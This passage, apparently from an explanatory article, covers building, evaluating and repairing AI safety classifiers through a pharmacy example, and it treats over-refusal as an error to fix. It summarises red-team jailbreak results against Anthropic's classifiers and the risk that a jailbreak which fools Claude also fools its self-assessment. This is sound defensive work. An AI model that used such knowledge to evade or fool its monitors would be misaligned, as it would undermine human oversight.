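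Self-assessment can pick up misuse that no specialised classifier was trained to find, because it isn't tied to a constitution about one kind of weapon. According to Zhang, Xia and colleagues, since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and it has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Misuse found this way can expose a gap in a specification.

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is also a prompted model, so these figures measure agreement between two models and would not reveal mistakes that both make.

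Because misuse is rare, most flags would still be wrong. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, there would be 780 correct flags and almost 10,000 false ones. Reviewers couldn't read them all, which is why the priority score is useful. The large number of false flags also makes self-assessment better suited to finding cases for people to study than to blocking users.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that has tricked Claude into answering may also trick it into calling the conversation safe. A separate classifier is worse at interpreting the conversation but took no part in it. That is a good reason to keep both. For testing a specification, though, independence from the specification matters most, and a self-assessment that sometimes fails can still point to a topic the rules left out.

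### Correcting model labels with a small human sample

Somebody still has to decide what the right answer was. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model did the right thing with a specific input. One example is a question about the appropriate dose of a drug, where the user means no harm but a bad answer could cause it. Anthropic also points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on tests that somebody built.

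The pharmacists can decide the right answer for a few hundred questions, but not for all their traffic. A model can label everything, but it may misread the rules or use the outdated table. The pharmacy can combine the two by having the model label all the questions and the pharmacists label a random sample of the same ones. The sample shows how far the model's labels shift the estimate, and the pharmacy adds the difference back:

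corrected error rate = model's rate on all questions + (pharmacists' rate on the sample − model's rate on the sample)

Suppose the pharmacy has 20,000 logged questions. By the model's labels, the classifier was wrong on 2.0% of them. The pharmacists label 500 at random and find 22 mistakes by the classifier, or 4.4%. The model's labels show 12 mistakes on the same 500, or 2.4%, and ten of these are among the pharmacists' 22. The corrected error rate is:

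2.0% + (4.4% − 2.4%) = 4.0%

The model's labels alone would have given an estimate of 2.0%, with a margin of sampling error of 0.2 points, but that margin doesn't account for the model's labeling errors. The corrected estimate has a 95% margin of about 1.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the pharmacists' sample alone. Without the model, the pharmacists would have had to label about 750 questions to get the same precision.

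Statisticians have long used corrections of this kind, and a recent version is called prediction-powered inference. It works even if the model's labels are badly biased, because the sample measures the bias. But if the model's labels are only weakly related to the pharmacists', they add noise, and the pharmacy would do better to ignore them. The correction removes the outdated table's errors only if the pharmacists label by their own judgement rather than from the table.

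The correction fixes the overall rate but doesn't show which questions are wrong, and a random sample of 500 can still miss a rare fault like the one with the cough medicine.

Mistakes are also easier to understand if the pharmacists sample flagged and allowed questions separately. Suppose the classifier flagged 1,000 of the 20,000 questions. The pharmacists read 250 flagged questions and find that 50 should have been allowed. They also read 250 allowed questions and find five that should have been flagged. Scaled up to all 20,000 questions, this gives 200 wrong flags and 380 missed questions, an overall error rate of 2.9%. Dividing the 55 mistakes by the 500 questions read would give 11%, which is too high because flagged questions make up half the sample but only 5% of the traffic.

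The classifier's overall accuracy was 97%, but it flagged only about 800 of the 1,180 questions it should have flagged, missing almost a third. The estimate of how many it missed depends heavily on the five mistakes among the questions it allowed. Given the sampling error in that group alone, the classifier could have caught anywhere from about 48% to 87% of the forbidden questions. The pharmacists could narrow this range by reading more of the allowed questions, especially those that scored just below the threshold, as long as they record how likely each question was to be chosen and weight the results accordingly.

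## Correcting the specification and retraining

Suppose the pharmacy's guard, trained on the original two rules, keeps turning parents away. The rules may be at fault, but the error may also come from the generator, the labeller, the threshold or the design of the classifier, and editing the rules won't fix any of those.

### Finding the source of a failure

The pharmacists can take a question the guard got wrong and work down this list until something fits:

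| What they find | Likely source | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The rules give the wrong label, two labels or none | Specification | Edit the rules, then relabel |
| The rules are right, but no training example resembles the question | Generator | Generate the missing kind |
| Similar examples exist, but their labels break the rules | Labeller | Fix its instructions, then relabel |
| Questions rank in the right order, but too many fall on the wrong side of the cut-off | Threshold | Reset it |
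| The classifier can't see or can't understand a fact that decides the label | Architecture | Show it more, or use a larger model |

The parent's question stops at the first row, because R1 flags it and R2 allows it. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would allow parents' questions without changing the rules, but it would also allow everything else scoring between 0.5 and 0.8, including questions the pharmacists want flagged.

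Sometimes the problem is the threshold. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a small Polish classifier that gives separate scores for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They tested it on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful requests. An early version gave the self-harm requests an average self-harm score of only 0.27, compared with 0.81 on data like its training data. But its AUC, the chance that a random self-harm request scores higher than a random request of another kind, was 0.94. The classifier still ranked the requests well, so a lower threshold could recover most of the lost performance. For crime the AUC was only 0.72, and changing the threshold would not fix the poor ranking.

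A new threshold has to be chosen on data that includes harmless text. Gadzi Język has none, and 505 of its 520 requests concern crime. When Górski and colleagues rescaled the scores and chose thresholds using part of this dataset, the final classifier flagged every safe text as crime. Settings chosen on balanced data lowered the false-positive rate to 5.5%, but the average F1 across the five categories on Gadzi Język fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

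Model size can matter too. When Sharma and colleagues set classifiers of several sizes to catch the same share of attacks, the larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry exam questions. This supports their view that the high false-positive rate on graduate-level questions came at least partly from a small model's limits, which editing the constitution would not remove.

### A repair that left the rules alone

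Anthropic's separate classifiers for questions and answers could miss harm that was clear only when the two were read together. More training examples wouldn't have helped the answer classifier, because it didn't receive the question. Similarly, a pharmacy safety classifier given only "Yes, 5 ml is fine" can't determine whether the dose is safe, because the answer doesn't say who will take the medicine.

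Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer alongside the question while Claude is still writing. This required no special training, because their usual classifier for users' messages also worked on whole exchanges.

Red teamers then found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query. Four of the jailbreaks against the older design got at least half-detailed answers to all eight test questions, and these took 27 hours to find on average. Only one jailbreak did this against the new design, and it took 100 hours to find. Some of the improvement may come from using a larger model to read the answers, since the old answer classifier was smaller. The new design also cost about 50% more to run, until later changes made it much cheaper.

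### Adding what the classifier wrongly refused

When a classifier refuses too much, the constitution may lack a harmless category. Sharma and colleagues used a feedback loop in which they added wrongly refused topics to the constitution and retrained. This lowered false positives in preliminary experiments, but they do not report by how much.

Correcting the specification and retraining requires a good supply of harmless questions near the boundary of what the classifiers should block. In a sample of 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude would have answered, a far higher rate than on ordinary traffic. A team will find categories missing from the specification much faster by reading those refusals than by reading refusals at random.

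New categories have to be narrow. If the pharmacy noticed that parents were being refused and added "questions about children's medicines" to its harmless list, the generator might also write questions about giving a child a second dose an hour after the first, all labelled "allow". The loop wouldn't detect this mistake, because it checks only refusals. For the same reason, it would miss dangerous topics that the harmful half of the specification leaves out.

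Each round therefore also needs a check on forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests, which repeat earlier attacks on every new version. A classifier can improve on average while becoming much weaker against one kind of attack.

### From an edited rule to a new version

The pharmacists' revised specification allows most of the parents' questions but flags those that mention an earlier dose. The next step is to find the training examples that the revision affects.

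Of the original 10,000 examples, 400 fell under both old rules, with 300 labelled "flag" and 100 labelled "allow". Suppose 40 of the 400 mention an earlier dose. The new labels might then look like this:

| Old label | New label "allow" | New label "flag" |
|---|---|---|
| "Flag" | 270 | 30 |
| "Allow" | 90 | 10 |

The edit changes 280 labels. Changing every "flag" to "allow" would have fixed the 270 but mislabelled the 30, and it would have missed the 10 dangerous questions that R2 had allowed.

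The pharmacy can use provenance records to find these 400, but the new specification also has rules for history, fiction and animals, so relabelling all 10,000 examples is safer. The pharmacy should run the same labeller twice, once with the old rules and once with the new ones, and compare the results. If it compared the new labels with the stored ones instead, it couldn't tell the effects of the edit from the labeller's inconsistency. The pharmacists should then read a sample of the changed labels to look for unexpected changes.

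Relabelling works only if the text contains the facts the new rule needs. "How much paracetamol can I give my son?" was a good example for R1, but the table can't be used to answer it without an age or a weight. The pharmacy has to decide how to treat such questions and generate new ones that give the age. It also needs questions about dogs, which the old rules never produced. For the exceptions to Rule 1, the best new examples come in pairs that differ only in whether the parent mentions an earlier dose. Each augmented copy needs its own new label.

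The pharmacy should retrain from the original language model with the same settings rather than continue training the old classifier. Continuing would take less compute, but the new data would first have to undo what the classifier learned from the old labels. Anthropic got poorer results when it started from a safety-trained model, which suggests that a model can retain what it learned earlier about what to flag.

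Then the pharmacy can compare the two versions of the classifier on a fixed set of questions. The labels must come from the pharmacists' own judgement, because under labels from the old rules every correction would count as an error. Separately trained classifiers may also score on different scales, so each version needs its own threshold, chosen to give the same false-positive rate on the same harmless questions.

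Suppose the fixed set has 1,000 questions. The new version corrects 34 of the old one's mistakes and makes 12 new ones, so accuracy rises by 2.2 percentage points. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the new version is better on average, but someone still needs to read the 12 new mistakes. If nine of them allow a second dose too soon, the new version has replaced annoying mistakes with dangerous ones, and the pharmacy shouldn't release it.

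Some answers will change only because training is random. The pharmacy can estimate how many by retraining the old version with a different random seed and counting the differences. If that also changes 40 answers, most of the 46 changes may have little to do with the new rule.

### Writing data for a weakness found in a test

A fixed test loses some of its value each time a team uses it to decide what to repair. Górski and colleagues noticed that the requests in their test, Gadzi Język, are mostly orders, such as "Write how…", while most of their training examples were statements. They had a model write 340 crime requests and 272 sexual ones in the style of the test. The model's content filter blocked about 90% of the self-harm requests, so they wrote 200 of those from templates.

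F1 for crime rose from 0.675 in the first version to 0.985 in the version with the new crime examples. This rise is not good evidence that the new examples fixed the classifier. A classifier that flagged all 520 requests as crime would also score 0.985, because 505 of them are, and a version from before the new examples had already reached the same score.

In a more controlled experiment, removing all the synthetic data from one version lowered its average F1 on Gadzi Język from 0.63 to 0.47. The synthetic data clearly helped on this test, but it is harder to say whether it made a better classifier, because the team had written the data to resemble the test.

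Results on other data are mixed. In a separate set of Polish prompts, some harmful requests were framed as role-play or fiction. Baszta's F1 was 1.9 points lower on these prompts than on the plain ones, while the F1 of Sójka, a Polish classifier of similar size, was 8.7 points lower. The difference suggests that Baszta had learned something useful about disguised requests, although it could be chance. Baszta beat Sójka on two of four outside benchmarks and lost on the other two. A third Polish classifier of the same size beat Baszta on three of the four.

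The team had also used Gadzi Język to choose the best version of Baszta. Differences between versions that looked important there mostly disappeared on the outside benchmarks. Górski and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point out that searching for copied text can't detect copied style. Their search found no Gadzi Język requests in the training data, but it found 899 of the 900 questions from another benchmark, PL-Guard, on which Baszta would have scored almost perfectly.

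When a test reveals a weakness, the pharmacists should work out the general cause, such as parents who only imply an earlier dose, and generate varied examples of it. They can add the test questions that revealed the weakness to the development data, then measure the result with a second test that nobody has consulted. For part of their test data, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not in the training data, so a classifier couldn't score well by recognising a familiar attacker's habits.

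### When one classifier helps train the next

After a few rounds of repair, the pharmacy could use an old classifier to label or filter the next data set. This saves work, but the data may lose variety and may keep repeating an error in a rule.

Loss of variety is the better-known problem. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that successive generations of language models, each trained on the previous one's output, first lost rare content and eventually produced nonsense. They called this model collapse. It is now mostly of historical interest, because developers don't have to discard the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that replacing real data with each generation's output led to collapse, but adding the output to the real data avoided it.

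The mechanism still matters for rare questions. Suppose 0.02% of the pharmacy's questions are about dogs, and each new generator learns only from 10,000 examples written by the previous one. The chance that a round contains no dog questions is 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. If that happens, later generators have no dog questions to learn from. Returning to the specification and the chat logs in every round avoids most of this loss.

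Using real questions doesn't correct a wrong rule, though. If the outdated table lists the cough medicine as "allow", a classifier trained on that label will also apply it to new customers' questions about the medicine, and the next classifier will learn the same error.

An old classifier can undo a correction. Suppose the pharmacists update the table and generate 60 new questions about giving the cough medicine to a child, all correctly labelled "flag". If the pipeline still uses the old classifier to remove mislabelled examples, it will probably discard most of the 60, because the old classifier confidently allows them. Any filter or labeller trained on the old rules has to be replaced before the new data is processed.

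Relabelling with the old guard would also hide the contradiction between R1 and R2, because at a threshold of 0.5 it labels all 400 of the parents' questions "flag". Storing its score of 0.75 instead of a firm label would preserve the uncertainty, but not the reason for it.

Cunningham and colleagues used stored scores of this kind to train the low-compute check on Claude's internal activity. They replaced the labels from the synthetic pipeline with scores from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, and the check performed about as well with either. This was only one round, and both the scores and the original labels ultimately came from a constitution, so the result provides little evidence about whether errors in the rules would fade or persist.

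### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

A classifier that receives the rules along with each text doesn't need retraining when the rules change. However, it is hard to make it apply those rules instead of what it has already learned to treat as harmful. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE to do this with a method they call Contradictory Example Training.

For each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and drug sales, the researchers wrote a moderate policy and four variants, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five smaller variations of each policy, for instance by removing one group from the list of protected groups. This gave those subjects 15 to 25 policies each. The same text appears in training with different labels, each correct under the policy shown with it, so a model that only learns what hate speech usually looks like will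 get many examples wrong.

Conflicting labels are useful here because the model can see which policy produced each one. The pharmacy's guard had no such information.

The team tested CoPE on texts and policy variations it hadn't seen in training. Its F1 was higher than GPT-4o's for hate speech (0.91 against 0.87), toxicity (0.90 against 0.75), sexual content (0.89 against 0.82) and harassment (0.73 against 0.30). The two tied on self-harm and, at 0.84, on an outside hate speech benchmark. GPT-4o is now an old model, but CoPE has only 9 billion parameters, answers in under 0.2 seconds and runs on a single graphics card.

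Many newer systems reason about the policy before they answer, which takes longer. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained a small model at the bank Capital One to judge a message against a list of policies and decide for each one whether it needs to reason. They compared it with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and with classifiers whose categories are fixed in training, using policies held back from AdaGuard's training:

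| Model | F1 | Average seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, fixed categories | 0.737 | 0.8 |
| WildGuard, fixed categories | 0.775 | 1.4 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 0.866 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | 0.882 | 7.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 0.867 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 0.777 | 63.0 |

The times are averages over all the benchmarks in the study. More reasoning made gpt-oss-safeguard much slower and less accurate. Reasoning also sometimes hurt during AdaGuard's training. By the end of training, it corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model used it and changed a right verdict to a wrong one in about 17%.

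The table doesn't show whether the pharmacy should retrain, because nobody had retrained the fixed classifiers for these policies. The test data also came from the same synthetic pipeline as AdaGuard's training data, which probably favours AdaGuard.

A classifier trained on data for the exact task may still be more accurate than a model working from a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from a prompt. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. However, the prompts described the task in a few paragraphs and didn't include the whole constitution,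 and both models are now old.

Models that read the specification at run time can be corrected faster than classifiers that must be retrained. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI's internal version lets the company change policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches new models with strict policies, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the models. This approach can require a lot of compute, however. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

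The two approaches also work well together. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI systems in which a fast classifier picks out sensitive topics and sends only those to a check that uses more compute. The pharmacy could use a run-time reader while it retrains its guard, then return to the classifier, which uses less compute, once the new version passes its tests.

With a large collection of policies, a system may also fail to find the right one. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge whether AI agents acted safely. The model reads short descriptions of the available policies and retrieves up to five in full before deciding. Its average F1 across six benchmarks was 88.2%, compared with 85.8% for a version trained without policy selection.

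During reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which RePolicy retrieved the correct policy rose from 94.4% to 98.5%. But it also retrieved more policies per case, 3.2 on average instead of 1.9, which makes it easier to include the right one. If the pharmacy kept separate policies for children and animals, a dog owner's question could still go to the children's policy, which might allow it because the owner gave a weight. The pharmacists would then have to check which policy the system used before editing either one.

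None of these systems corrects a fault in the rules. With the outdated table, a retrained guard and a run-time reader will both allow the cough medicine for a child. Under the original R1, both will probably flag the question about Freud. CoPE is deliberately trained not to rely on a general sense of what is harmful, so the better the training works, the less likely the model is to depart from a silly rule. Kazemi Rad and colleagues haven't fully tested how AdaGuard handles poorly specified policies.

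When R1 and R2 contradict each other, a retrained guard treats all the parents' questions much alike, but a run-time reader has to choose between the rules for each question, and a small change in a parent's wording may change its choice. A run-time reader also has no training set where the pharmacists could find conflicting labels, so they would have to look for the contradiction in the rules or the logged answers.

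Once the pharmacy finds and corrects a faulty rule, a model that reads the specification at run time can apply the correction to the next customer. It will apply a mistaken edit just as quickly, so the pharmacy still needs to run its fixed set of tests before each change goes live.
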